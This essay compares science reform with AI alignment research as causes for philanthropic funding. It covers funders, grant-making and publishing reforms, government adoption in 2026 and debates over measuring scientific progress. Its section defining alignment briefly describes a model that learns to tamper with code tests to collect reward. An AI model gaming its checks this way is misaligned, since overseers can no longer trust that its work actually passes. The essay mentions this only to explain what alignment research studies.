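# Science reform and AI alignment research: which does more good if transformative AI may be near?

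## What is science reform, and why compare it with AI alignment research?

Science reform is deliberate change to how institutions (mostly grant agencies, universities, journals and laboratories) fund, organise, check and publish research. Reformers hope to produce better knowledge, or the same knowledge sooner. Since about 2012, some philanthropists and researchers have treated science reform as a candidate for the best use of charitable money. They reason that much of the world's gain in health and income comes from science, and that the system producing it has obvious faults.

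AI alignment research is technical work to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Many people in the same circles consider it more urgent than science reform, because they expect AI to change the world within a decade or so, and reforms to grant-making or peer review may take longer than that to produce results. The dispute is partly about how slow reform is and how soon transformative AI will arrive, and partly about how to weigh two very different kinds of good.

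### The terms

A case from economics shows the kind of practice reformers object to. GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the most cost-effective charities, reads a lot of research on poverty. Its *Meta-research* (2012) reproduces a journal referee's comment on a submitted paper. The referee thought the questions very important and the methods decent, but advised against publication unless the authors came up with "new and positive results". Journals that follow such advice fill up with studies that happened to come out well, and their readers never learn about the others. One remedy on GiveWell's list was a journal that accepts or rejects a study based on its preregistered plan, which researchers file before they see any results, so that a dull finding can't lead to rejection.

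That is one of many science reforms, and reformers disagree about how to prioritize them. *Come and daydream with me about science reform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, asked readers how they would spend $100 million on fixing science. Its writer had come across people in their reading who wanted more freedom for scientists, others who wanted to abolish peer review, and others who simply wanted more funding.

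Metascience is the study of how science works, often using data or experiments, and many reforms draw on it. The economist Heidi Williams describes an example in *Metascience 101*, a podcast series from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. A drug patent lasts 20 years, and a firm has to file for it before clinical trials start, so a drug that needs 18 years of trials keeps only two years of protection. Williams and colleagues gathered data on cancer drugs to find out whether firms neglect drugs that need long trials. They estimated that shorter trials would lead firms to develop many more drugs, saving many years of life. The study is metascience, and changing the patent rules or trial requirements in response would be science reform.

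Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, defined transformative AI in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave more concrete criteria. AI would qualify if it could do, unaided, everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that then transforms civilisation. It would also qualify if it could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or behind more than half of all wages, for about what it costs to employ people. Software that makes office work somewhat quicker falls far short of this. Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it.

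Under the version of the definition that concerns scientists, transformative AI would automate the work that science reformers want to improve, which might cut short the benefits of reform.

A person's timelines are the probabilities they give to transformative AI arriving by various dates. In 2016, Karnofsky put the probability of it arriving by 2036 at 10% or more. Many people who work on AI now expect it much sooner.

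Alignment research aims to make powerful AI systems reliably act as people intend, without unintended or harmful behaviour, according to *The Alignment Project*, the British government grants service's notice for a research fund of that name. In a typical problem, developers reward a model for writing code that passes a set of tests, and the model learns to tamper with the tests. An alignment researcher might look for a training method that removes this behaviour, or for a way to detect it by inspecting the model's internal workings.

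### Why the two causes compete

Science reform and AI alignment research compete partly because one large funder pays for both. Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that it has distributed more than $4 billion and began backing AI safety research centres and training programmes in 2015, when very few people were thinking hard about AI safety. It also funds organisations that try to speed up scientific and technological development, as its *Abundance and Growth* sets out. Jordan Dworkin, who runs that innovation policy portfolio, previously led metascience policy at the Federation of American Scientists.

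In July 2026 Caleb Watney took charge of both Coefficient Giving's American AI policy work and the fund that houses its innovation policy work. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) notes that he had earlier managed metascience and AI together at the Institute for Progress. Other donors also support both science and AI alignment. For example, Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that mainly supports scientific research, helps fund the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* puts at over £27 million.

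Money cut from science reform does not automatically go to alignment, though. Berger explains that Coefficient Giving splits its budget at the highest level according to how much weight it puts on different worldviews, because comparing causes by almost any single unit would send all the money to one of them. So the two fields do compete for money, but less directly than in a one-for-one trade.

The competition for people may be tighter. In December 2012 GiveWell met eight young scientists and technologists to discuss problems with research. According to GiveWell's *December 2, 2012 meeting about meta-research* (2012), these included biology labs that select for obedience, psychology experiments with too few subjects, and machine-learning researchers who tune their models to test data that they shouldn't have looked at. One of the eight was Dario Amodei, then at Stanford's medical school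 and now the head of the AI company Anthropic. Another was Paul Christiano, then a theoretical computer scientist at Berkeley and later one of the best-known alignment researchers. Jacob Steinhardt and David Dalrymple also attended and later worked on AI safety. One meeting of people GiveWell already knew isn't a representative sample, but it supports the argument that science reform and alignment draw on the same small pool of technically trained, reform-minded people.

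Both causes could also do a lot of good per dollar. In *Science Policy and Infrastructure*, Karnofsky made what he called a very rough argument for reform. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, was spending about $30 billion a year. A good policy organisation costs $15 million to $30 million a year. If it made the NIH 1% more efficient, the gain would be worth $300 million a year, or 10 to 20 times the cost. The arithmetic is correct, but the 1% is an assumption, and the argument includes no evidence that a policy organisation could achieve it.

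Estimates of the good done by alignment research are large because the stakes are high. If advanced AI could cause a catastrophe for everyone alive, the estimated benefit of research is enormous even if it lowers the chance by only a small fraction of a percentage point. Berger counts grants of this type among the bets that will probably fail but are justified by how much good a rare success would do. The estimate also depends on how much a given grant lowers the risk, which nobody has measured.

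### How funders compare causes

Coefficient Giving and many similar donors judge every candidate cause by three criteria. Coefficient Giving's *Cause Selection* lists them as importance (how many individuals the problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little attention it gets from others, especially other big philanthropists) and tractability (whether a funder has clear ways to make progress on it). Berger's example of a neglected problem is Strep A, a bacterial disease that kills nearly as many people as HIV/AIDS but gets around a hundredth of the money for vaccine research.

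The tests help sort causes but do not give them a score. Berger says Coefficient Giving now gives more weight to importance and neglectedness because it has seen surprising progress on problems that once looked hopeless. That shift is somewhat relevant to science reform, because critics have usually attacked its tractability.

Neglectedness matters because the average value of a cause can differ from its marginal value. Average value is the good done so far divided by the money spent. Marginal value is the good that one more dollar, or one more person, would do now. Suppose donors have spent $100 million on one invented cause and produced benefits worth $2 billion, an average of $20 per dollar. They have spent $2 million on a second and produced $10 million, an average of $5 per dollar. The first cause's best projects are already funded, so its next $1 million would produce only $3 million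 of benefit. The second still has a good unfunded project that would produce $4 million of benefit from $1 million. A donor deciding today should choose the second cause, even though its average value is a quarter of the first's.

People can easily confuse total value with marginal value when discussing science. GiveWell's 2012 case for meta-research relied on the observation that many of philanthropy's most impressive successes came from funding research, which is a fact about past totals. Karnofsky's 1% argument is closer to a marginal one, since he imagined a first organisation in an empty field, but for the same reason a donor can learn little from it about the value of a fifth or tenth organisation.

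### How science reform became a candidate cause

GiveWell became interested in science reform after its own frustrations as a user of research. In 2011 it checked a prominent estimate of the cost-effectiveness of deworming, which had been public since 2006. Getting the underlying details took months of correspondence, and the estimate turned out to be wrong by a factor of about 100. In 2012 GiveWell ranked "meta-research", meaning improving academics' incentives, as its second-highest priority, after global health and nutrition. It had found no foundation focused on the area. The team then spent much of its exploratory time on meta-research, which Coefficient Giving's *GiveWell Labs Update* describes as still a fairly young field.

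By 2015 the emphasis had moved. GiveWell's *Science policy and infrastructure* (2015), the original posting of Karnofsky's essay with the 1% argument, was chiefly about the trouble that the life sciences have in supporting attempts at breakthroughs. The first reader to comment was Muehlhauser, who asked why the list of problems left out preregistration, replication and better peer review. Karnofsky answered that irreproducible results probably do less harm in laboratory biology than in clinical trials or social science, and that other funders were already working on the problem. Two strands of reform were visible in that exchange, one after more reliable findings and the other after bolder ones, and they do not always want the same changes. (Muehlhauser later ran the American AI policy portfolio at Coefficient Giving, and helped to recruit Watney to take it over.)

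Karnofsky proposed an organisation that would bring together great scientists and great policy analysts. Sceptics told him that academic culture was too entrenched to change and that funding the best research directly would do more good. He replied that policy change often goes from looking futile to looking inevitable in a short time. He thought the odds were better than usual here because people largely agreed on what was wrong, the institutions were technocratic and free to follow their own judgement, nobody was already pushing specific proposals full-time, and many of the changes had no obvious opponents. But he had found nobody both qualified and willing to lead such a group. The Institute for Progress, which Watney co-founded in 2022 with early support from Open Philanthropy, does a good part of the work he described.

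A year after that essay, Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy planned to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority for 2016. Science reform stayed on its list of interests, but AI risk had become the higher priority.

The idea came up again in the early 2020s on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. EA Forum's *Metascience* indexes dozens of posts from 2021 and 2022, including two entries on science in a 2022 prize contest for new causes. PabloAMC's *Science policy as a possible EA cause area* (2022) is representative. PabloAMC, a physicist, suggested that universities bar their staff from refereeing for high-fee journals, and that research, teaching and refereeing become separate jobs. A commenter doubted that lower journal fees would change what science anyone does. PabloAMC admitted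 that the refereeing idea needed a lot more thought, and the post contains no estimate of what success would be worth, beyond a guess in the comments that publishers account for about a tenth of the cost of science. The post was reasonable as an invitation to study the question, but it gave donors who already had an alternative very little reason to switch.

In *Science policy and infrastructure*, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on high-impact careers, now rates the area "Sometimes recommended" and says readers might do even more good by working on one of its top-priority problems. It most favors reforms that push research in safer directions, and is less interested in progress across the board. Some newer charitable funding is mainly for AI work instead. For example, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announces a fund whose primary focus is technical AI safety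 and AI governance.

### The main positions

Some people think science reform is worth funding whatever happens with AI, because the gains are large and transformative AI may come late or not at all. Others think reform is pointless if transformative AI is near, because a reform that takes fifteen years to bring benefits is worth little if AI takes over research in five. A third group thinks AI makes reform more urgent. *How AI could slow scientific progress*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises their argument that papers have multiplied without a matching rise in breakthroughs, and that AI could widen the gap if institutions keep rewarding quantity. A fourth group would fund reform mainly where it improves AI safety research, for instance by getting grants to alignment researchers faster or checking their results more carefully.

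## What do reformers propose, and what has been adopted?

Governments award most science funding project by project. A scientist writes a proposal, a panel of other scientists scores it, and the agency funds the highest-scoring proposals until its budget runs out. The scientist later submits the results to a journal, where a few unpaid referees advise the editor on whether to publish them. Reformers see faults in nearly every step and have proposed ways to fix them.

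*Science: A New Golden Age*, a report to President Trump by Michael Kratsios (2026), director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, contains the fullest official list of science's problems and proposed fixes. Researchers and philanthropists had argued for many of these ideas for years. Now the US government has taken them up, so science reform is less neglected than it was in 2012, when GiveWell could find no foundation focused on it.

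### Choosing what to fund

Reviewers who rate the same NIH grant proposal often contradict one another, Kratsios notes, and this disagreement does more damage when an agency can fund only one proposal in ten. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany spent two years trying distributed peer review, in which applicants review each other's proposals. The Research on Research Institute, an international network that studies how research works, evaluated the trial and reported that applicants liked the method, but that its decisions had only limited overlap with those of a traditional panel.

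In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak applications, fund any that they all consider outstanding, and draw lots among the good ones in between. The panel no longer spends days ranking proposals that it can't really tell apart, and well-connected scientists have no advantage within the draw. The funder can also compare the draw's winners and losers later, knowing that only chance separated them. But the draw ignores anything reviewers can tell about which of the good applications are better, so it makes sense only where they can tell little. City Journal lists lotteries among the mechanisms that Kratsios urges, but in his chapter on funding he mentions partly random awards only as something Britain has studied.

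Many reformers think review panels are too cautious as well as inconsistent. Suppose four reviewers each give one proposal 7 out of 10, and give another 10, 10, 3 and 3. The first wins on average, 7 to 6.5, even though two reviewers gave the second a perfect score. A "golden ticket" lets one reviewer push a proposal like the second through despite colleagues' doubts. A private foundation in Denmark has tried this together with anonymous applications. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic science outside medicine, has begun piloting golden tickets in one of its directorates.

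Another group would fund people rather than projects. To get a short project grant, a scientist has to promise results and usually has to show preliminary data from the same project. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of biomedical research, instead gives chosen scientists roughly $10 million over seven years, asks for little reporting and tolerates early failure. These scientists can drop an idea that isn't working without losing their labs. Kratsios cites a 2011 study by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, which found that they produced high-impact papers at nearly twice the rate of similar scientists with federal funding. Nintil's blog post *Limits and Possibilities of Metascience* rates the study less highly and reports general agreement in the field that it wouldn't change anyone's mind.

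Funding people rather than projects also tends to favour those with a long record, and the ageing of American scientists is already a problem. The average age of NIH lead investigators rose from 39 in 1980 to 51 in 2008. Kratsios would therefore expand fellowships that students can take from one university to another.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, mostly relies on individual programme managers rather than consensus panels. Each manager chooses a technical goal, recruits teams to pursue it and decides which of them to fund. Congress has copied the model for health (ARPA-H) and energy (ARPA-E). Under this model, a strange idea doesn't need majority support, but the programme depends heavily on one person's judgement. Kratsios therefore wants agencies to bring in excellent scientists and entrepreneurs for short terms and give them real discretion.

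Fast grants are meant to shorten the wait for funding. An NIH applicant who applies in February is unlikely to get an answer by the end of the year, and some grants take up to 20 months. One privately funded American programme made decisions in 48 hours on applications that took half an hour to write. The White House now wants federal agencies to offer similar grants for exploratory work, with applications of a few pages and decisions in under a month.

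When a goal is clear but the way to reach it isn't, a funder can offer a prize and pay only for success. Teams competing for a private $10 million prize for suborbital spaceflight spent hundreds of millions of dollars. Prizes are much less useful for open-ended research, because nobody can specify the result in advance. For that kind of research, some reformers prefer regranting, in which a funder gives working scientists money to pass on to others whose work they rate highly. Kratsios suggests barring these scientists from funding anyone at their own institution, which would help prevent favouritism.

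### Building different kinds of laboratory

The standard NIH grant pays about a quarter of a million dollars a year for a project planned in advance. It suits questions that a professor and a few students can answer. Mapping the wiring of a mammal's brain needs a stable team of engineers for years, but students leave when they graduate, and a company has little reason to pay for a map that it would have to give away.

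A focused research organisation is a temporary non-profit start-up that hires professional scientists and engineers to reach one technical milestone, releases its tools or data publicly, and then closes. Such teams could fill a gap that Kratsios describes as work for ten to a hundred people, costing tens of millions of dollars and lasting about five years. The planned closure keeps the organisation from becoming another permanent budget item. However, the model needs a milestone that can be defined at the start, and a lot of good science begins without one.

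The NSF has adopted the idea in its X-Labs programme. Kratsios calls it the first federal programme designed to fund independent research organisations outside traditional academic institutions. Teams work full-time, run their own affairs and receive money as they reach milestones.

Some reformers want new private institutes for nearly the opposite reason, to give scientists long stretches of freedom without milestones. The old model is the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where Einstein and Gödel worked. The newer Arc Institute in California funds its lead biologists for eight years at a time.

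### Checking results and publishing them

In 2009 a leading journal published a celebrated paper on a possible way to treat Alzheimer's disease. By 2012 other researchers had failed to reproduce its results, and the drug company behind the work had given up on the treatment. Scientists kept citing the paper, more than 800 times in all, and its authors retracted it only after 15 years. Kratsios uses this case to show how slowly science corrects itself when nobody has much reason to check.

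Registered reports, a version of the preregistration remedy on GiveWell's 2012 list, are meant to prevent such papers from getting lenient review. Referees criticise the plan before the authors collect any data, and the journal commits to publishing the study if the authors carry it out properly. Referees later check that the full paper followed the plan or explained any departures. The journal's commitment removes most of the reward for manipulating a dull result, and the criticism comes early enough to improve the experiment. The format suits studies that test a stated hypothesis, but is awkward for scientists who don't yet know what they are looking for.

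Funders can get more existing studies replicated by paying scientists to do it. Few scientists do it now because they get little credit for confirming other people's work. NIH has started an agency-wide replication initiative, and Kratsios also proposes prizes for replicating or disproving influential papers. He expects AI to make routine checking cheap. Software agents would rebuild the computing setup behind a paper, rerun the analysis and compare the output with the published claims. That should catch mistakes in the analysis, but not contaminated laboratory samples.

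Publishing reformers complain more broadly that journals reward tidy stories, so failed experiments and details of method rarely reach other scientists. Under one alternative, "publish, review, curate", authors post a paper online immediately, referees comment on it in public, and editors later select work they think deserves attention. Kratsios reports that some privately funded research organisations have gone further and stopped supporting journal publication. Their scientists release preprints, data and working notebooks, which colleagues review and try to replicate quickly.

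Hiring committees and grant panels use journal names as a shortcut for judging young scientists, and they will need another if journals lose that role. RoRI is studying how to turn public reviews into signals that funders can use.

### Agencies that test their own procedures

There is little evidence about which of these reforms works best. *New Science's Report on the NSF* (Matt Faherty, 2026) draws on dozens of conversations with scientists about how the agency should change. New Science is a non-profit that promotes new ways of doing biology. Faherty thinks nobody can yet judge most of the proposals properly, because funders have run so few experiments. The report's main recommendation is that the NSF and NIH do far more metascience.

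Kratsios wants every federal science agency to have a metascience unit for this purpose. An NIH unit, for instance, could choose at random which review panels get golden tickets, then track the projects that each group of panels funds. He wants each unit to report directly to its agency's head, publish its findings, and have money to give to programme managers who take part. Without that money, managers might refuse, and the unit could do little more than write reports.

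Agencies have had reasons for not doing this already. Congress may question an agency about a failed experiment, while mediocre routine practices attract little attention. Review panels also protect officials from blame, because officials can attribute any decision to the scientific community.

Randomising is easier than measuring the results. Faherty points out that there is no rigorous, widely accepted measure of the quality of scientific output. A unit that counts citations will favour reforms that raise citations, which may not produce better science.

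### Nielsen and Qiu's larger programme

A metascience unit tests changes that its agency is willing to consider. The physicist Michael Nielsen and the technologist Kanjun Qiu proposed something more ambitious in *A Vision of Metascience* (2022). They asked how science could keep finding and spreading better social processes, meaning the ways scientists get money, jobs, training and credit.

Nielsen and Qiu argue that outsiders can change scientific ideas more easily than scientific institutions. An unknown scientist with a better theory has a decent chance of winning, because other people can test it and the losers can't easily stop them. But the people who run the existing grant system control the money, so an unknown reformer with a better way of running grants has no such chance. Nielsen and Qiu want institutional change to become decentralised too, so that established centres of power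 can't block outsiders with better ideas. They hope this will lead to a much more varied set of places to do science, including places for work that hardly anyone can do now.

In "A Vision of Metascience", Michael Nielsen and Kanjun Qiu say they think metascience needs three elements: imaginative design, which means inventing processes that nobody has tried; research into how such processes perform; and "metascience entrepreneurs", who try to improve the social processes of science in ways that can scale. The psychologist Chris Chambers is a reasonable example of such an entrepreneur. He introduced registered reports at the journal *Cortex* in 2013, then spent years persuading other journals to offer them.

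The essay contains many sample designs. Marginal Revolution's *A Vision of Metascience* (2022), a post on an economics blog, highlighted "fund-by-variance", under which a funder backs the proposals that reviewers disagree about most. In the earlier example, the funder would choose the proposal with scores of 10, 10, 3 and 3. The rationale is that a small chance of an extraordinary result may be worth more than a large chance of a modest one. But reviewers may also disagree because some of them have spotted a fatal flaw.

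That difficulty affects the whole programme. New theories can replace old ones because scientists can test them by experiment. Without an accepted measure of good science, a funder can't easily tell a better new process from one with an energetic promoter. Research into how the new processes perform has to supply that test before anyone can count on the designers and entrepreneurs to improve anything. They also hope that change will follow what is best for science and humanity rather than what is politically popular, which matters more now that governments are the main adopters of their ideas.

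### Where adoption stands in late 2026

American experiments in grant-making began before the current administration. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 told the NSF to consider alternatives to its usual ways of reviewing and funding research. Under its previous director, the NSF agreed to let the Institute for Progress design and run experiments on the NSF's funding.

The push since July 2026 has been much larger. In a budget memo attached to Kratsios's report, the White House asks agencies for more grants of five years or longer, along with fast grants, prizes and metascience capabilities. Each agency with at least $3 billion a year for research and development had 90 days to submit an action plan. Federal agencies distribute about $200 billion a year for research and development, so small changes in procedure could affect a lot of research.

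The NSF has moved quickly, opening 12 funding calls worth more than $1.5 billion on 17 August. MeriTalk's *NSF Opens $1.5B Foundational-Research Portfolio* reports that the agency plans structured experiments in proposal design, length of award, review methods and speed. An agency spokesperson told FedScoop that the money depends on annual appropriations (*NSF offers $1.5 billion in foundational research funding*). FedScoop also puts X-Labs at $1.5 billion over ten years, which averages $150 million a year, less than 2% of the NSF's current budget. The agency still distributes most of its money in the older ways.

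In September the NSF announced an Office of Metascience. According to NSF's *Office of Metascience*, it is part of the director's office and has promised to share its experiments and findings publicly. Brian Stone, NSF's acting head, wrote in a letter published by the agency that the office would expand what works and retire what doesn't. On 8 October NSF was still promising to advertise the job of head, although RoRI had introduced Jason Gallo as the office's newly appointed director two weeks earlier.

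The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, mostly provides new equipment rather than reforming science. He directed the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, AI systems, scientific instruments and datasets to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The department's 17 national laboratories employ about 40,000 people. By December 2025 the department had announced agreements with 24 organisations, including leading AI companies, and it has since funded 14 projects in robotics, automated laboratories and the control of large experiments. The mission does include some reform, such as paying scientists to clean up and share data that they would otherwise abandon. Kratsios also presents the mission as a way to put his other proposals into practice.

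Britain started earlier, creating its Metascience Unit in 2024. RAND's *Supporting the UK Metascience Unit* describes it as the first of its kind inside any national government. Its staff work across the science ministry and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency, and a consortium led by RAND Europe helps them design experiments. In its first year the unit reported on distributed peer review, partly random awards and the consistency of reviewers' judgements. In October 2026 NSF and UKRI said they intended to work together on metascience and support an international network of such units.

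Faherty strongly supports most of Kratsios's recommendations, and thinks they may amount to the biggest overhaul of federal science policy since the Second World War if the government enacts them in full. So far, the government has produced mainly plans, pilots and new offices. The administration also proposed cutting the NSF's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion for 2026. The agency kept about $8.75 billion, but in April 2026 the administration proposed $4 billion for the following year.

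### Distrust, and the fear of political control

Many scientists don't want metascientists' help. RoRI's *Seize the Meta-Moment*, published in November 2026, covers 18 countries and draws on interviews and nearly 500,000 publications. Times Higher Education reports that researchers in the field often meet resistance from scholars committed to traditional peer review. Interviewees in Australia said grant reviewers were sometimes openly hostile, and attributed this to anxiety about funding research that would scrutinise the reviewers' own discipline. An Indian academy leader said of scientists there, "We only trust the peer review system and nothing else."

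Some of this is probably self-protection, but not all of it. Scientists in Korea feared that new procedures would mean more paperwork, which reformers say they want to cut. A scientist at NIH complained that metascientists "don't seem to be terribly interested in feedback from us". A reformer who wants scientists to cooperate with an experiment should take both concerns seriously.

Critics object more strongly to political interference, most visibly in the United States. A scholar of public administration told RoRI that the NSF's new office would do political rather than scientific work, and that an evaluation office needs to be independent and trusted. The day after Kratsios's report, the Union of Concerned Scientists, in *New Trump Administration Report Sets the Stage for Further Political Interference* (2026), accused the administration of 576 attacks on science, including firing experts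 and slashing funding. Ars Technica, in *White House report says Trump can usher in a "new golden age"* (2026), found the reform message odd from an administration that was trying to let political appointees end grants awarded on merit. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) had already accused politicians more generally of using real flaws in science as an excuse to destroy it.

Kratsios responds that federal science has to be politically accountable because the public pays for it. He argues that elected governments should set priorities and scientists should be free to decide how to pursue them. He also complains that agencies had themselves let politics into grant selection by rewarding diversity plans. His critics can reply that a government can easily go beyond setting priorities, as it does when it cancels a grant halfway through.

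The risk varies between reforms. A lottery is hard to steer towards a minister's friends or favourite theories. Giving programme managers more discretion is riskier, because a government that controls their appointment gains influence over everything they fund. Review panels help honest officials refuse political requests, though they may also give timid officials cover, as Kratsios complains. Putting a metascience unit in the director's office protects it from programme staff who dislike its findings, but leaves it closer to a director whom the president appoints.

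Many of the NSF scientists Faherty approached were reluctant to talk, apparently because they thought published criticism might help to justify the cuts. Those who did talk were open about the agency's weaknesses and keen to discuss reform. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Does it Take to Deliver a New Golden Age?* likewise treats Kratsios's report as a timely and constructive contribution. These reformers think the budget proposal is bad, but they still want to change a grant system they consider slow and timid.

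James Wilsdon, who runs RoRI and led its study, worries more that the attention will fade. Even in Britain, with its government unit, researchers told his team that nobody can yet build an academic career in metascience from scratch, and some called it a "side hustle". Wilsdon told Times Higher Education that the real test is whether data, relationships and habits of experimentation survive after politicians move on. Whether the NSF's office publishes an experiment in which one of the White House's favoured reforms fails will be an early test of its independence.

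## Do the reforms work, and how long do they take?

The best evidence on whether reforms improve research is about long grants to chosen scientists, registered reports and grant lotteries. Only some of it comes from studies that used random assignment.

### Evidence on particular reforms

To support funding people rather than projects, Kratsios cites *Incentives and Creativity*, by the economists Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso. They compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and worked mainly on NIH grants. They weighted the comparison group so that its earlier record resembled that of the HHMI group. After appointment, the HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than would be expected from the comparison group, and 96% more papers in the most-cited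 1%. They also had more flops, papers that did worse than anything they had published before. The increase in both hits and flops suggests that they were taking bigger risks.

But HHMI picks people it expects to do outstanding work, and its judges know things about them that a publication record doesn't show, so some of the gap probably reflects how well HHMI chooses. HHMI also gives its scientists both more money and more freedom, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. An agency that copied the seven-year terms without the budget might get a much smaller effect.

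*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 published registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Psychologists can't plausibly be right 96% of the time, so ordinary journals must be leaving out many failures or printing many false successes.

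The comparison's weakness is that authors chose which format to use. Many used registered reports to repeat earlier findings that they doubted, and those replications were more likely to fail in either format. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, tried to fix this by matching registered reports closely with standard papers, and noted how little evidence there was that the format worked as intended. Still, the replications can't easily explain away a gap of 52 percentage points, and the gap is in the outcome the reform was designed to change. It doesn't show whether psychologists discover more when they read a more honest literature.

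Funding lotteries ought to produce the cleanest evidence. In 2013 the Health Research Council of New Zealand began drawing lots among shortlisted grant applicants. HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, describes a study that followed 88 of them for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (plausible range 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43).

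The New Zealand trial compared having a grant with not having one. Because it didn't compare scientists chosen by lottery with scientists chosen by a panel, it can't show whether lotteries choose better or worse. It was also far too small. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, an earlier study of NIH applications from 1980 to 2000, estimates that a standard NIH research grant raised output by about 7%, or one extra paper in five years. Going by the New Zealand trial's margin of error, researchers would need roughly 5,000 applicants, not 88, to have a good chance of detecting an effect of that size.

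The British evidence is mostly about who applies. The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began drawing lots for its small research grants in 2022. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%. Their share of applications also rose, from 13% to 19%, so most of the change came from who applied rather than from fairer treatment of applicants. The trial had no control group, and other things may have changed over those years.

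More applicants also means more rejections. The British Academy reports that 244 people won grants of up to £10,000 in the 2025–26 round, a success rate of 19%, so about a thousand others applied without getting one. If a lottery attracts enough extra applicants, they may spend more time on applications than the lottery saves reviewers.

The most detailed recent evaluation is of 1000 Ideas, a scheme run by Austria's national science fund, the FWF, for research too speculative for ordinary grants. The awards are small (up to €175,000 over two years), the proposals are anonymous, and a draw settles some of the final choices. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) compared winners with rejected applicants, and with holders of the FWF's standard grants, before and after the awards. Winners went on to combine fields in more novel ways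 than rejected applicants did. Their citation counts also varied more than those of standard grant-holders, as one would hope from a scheme meant to fund risky research. Vingre reports in *Funding high-risk research* that about a quarter of the winners surveyed had failed to achieve their original aims, though most had no trouble publishing.

The lottery itself is largely untested because few proposals reached the draw. The evaluators found that novelty counted for more under the lottery and past citations for less. A fair draw can't favour novel proposals, so the greater weight on novelty must come from the jury's choice of finalists or from luck. The evaluators also credit the scheme, which spent €16.3 million, with €47.5 million in later grants, but scientists good enough to win one competitive grant would have won some of that money anyway.

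### Why progress is hard to measure

Faherty found no accepted measure of quality, so all these studies count papers, citations or unusual combinations of fields instead. Quality is hard to measure partly because a discovery's value may take decades to appear. Scientists also cite papers for many reasons besides merit, and a useful negative result may get few citations. A small number of discoveries account for much of the value of science, so a trial with a few hundred grants may not include one.

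American agencies are still looking for better ways to measure what research achieves. Under its *FY 2027 Annual Evidence Plan*, NSF plans to design ways in 2026 to measure the outcomes of its grants, and to pilot one of them in 2027. The candidate metrics include jobs and patents. NIH asked scientists how it should measure and reward scientific impact, with replies due by 19 August, in an email reprinted on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science (2026).

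The most ambitious attempt at a measure is the CD index, short for consolidation-disruption. It starts from the idea that a paper which overturns earlier work makes people stop citing that work. To score a paper, count the later papers that cite it but none of its references (a), those that cite both (b), and those that cite only its references (c). Then:

CD = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

The score runs from −1 to 1. If two later papers cite only the new paper and a third cites both it and an older source, the score is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

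In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and reported in *Nature* that disruptiveness had fallen steeply since the mid-twentieth century. Reformers found this very useful because it seemed to show that science was getting worse at making breakthroughs. The finding reached Congressional hearings and White House speeches.

A paper that appears to have no references automatically scores 1, because no later paper can cite its references and b and c are therefore both zero. By The Economist's account, Vincent Holst and colleagues in Belgium counted around 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with that top score. They checked a random hundred of each and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did contain references, which were missing from the database.

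Such errors matter because they were more common in older records. Suppose a database has lost the references of 10% of papers from 1950 but only 1% of those from 2000, and every other paper scores zero. The average would fall from 0.10 to 0.01 even though science hadn't changed. VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, reports that almost the entire decline disappears once the errors are corrected. His team sent the criticism to *Nature* in 2023, and the journal published it on 12 August 2026.

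Park, Leahey and Funk had already answered an earlier version of the criticism in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), and *Nature* printed their formal reply alongside the published criticism. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park teaches, they reran the analysis with the critics' data, exclusions and statistical model and still found a large decline, as big as the gap in score between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. They also complained that a fifth of the works in the critics' sample were non-research items such as obituaries and children's books, which really do have no references.

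Park's side also cites more than 100 other studies. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of this literature, includes an analysis of 463,000 physics papers that found a decline from about 1960, using a version of the index meant to be less sensitive to changes in the number of references. But studies that draw on similar citation records can share the same errors, so the number of studies is weaker evidence than it seems. The few measures that don't use citations are better support.

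The index can also fall for reasons unrelated to missing data. Alexander Petersen and colleagues argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) that the growing volume of citations pushes scores down. Their reanalysis suggested that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

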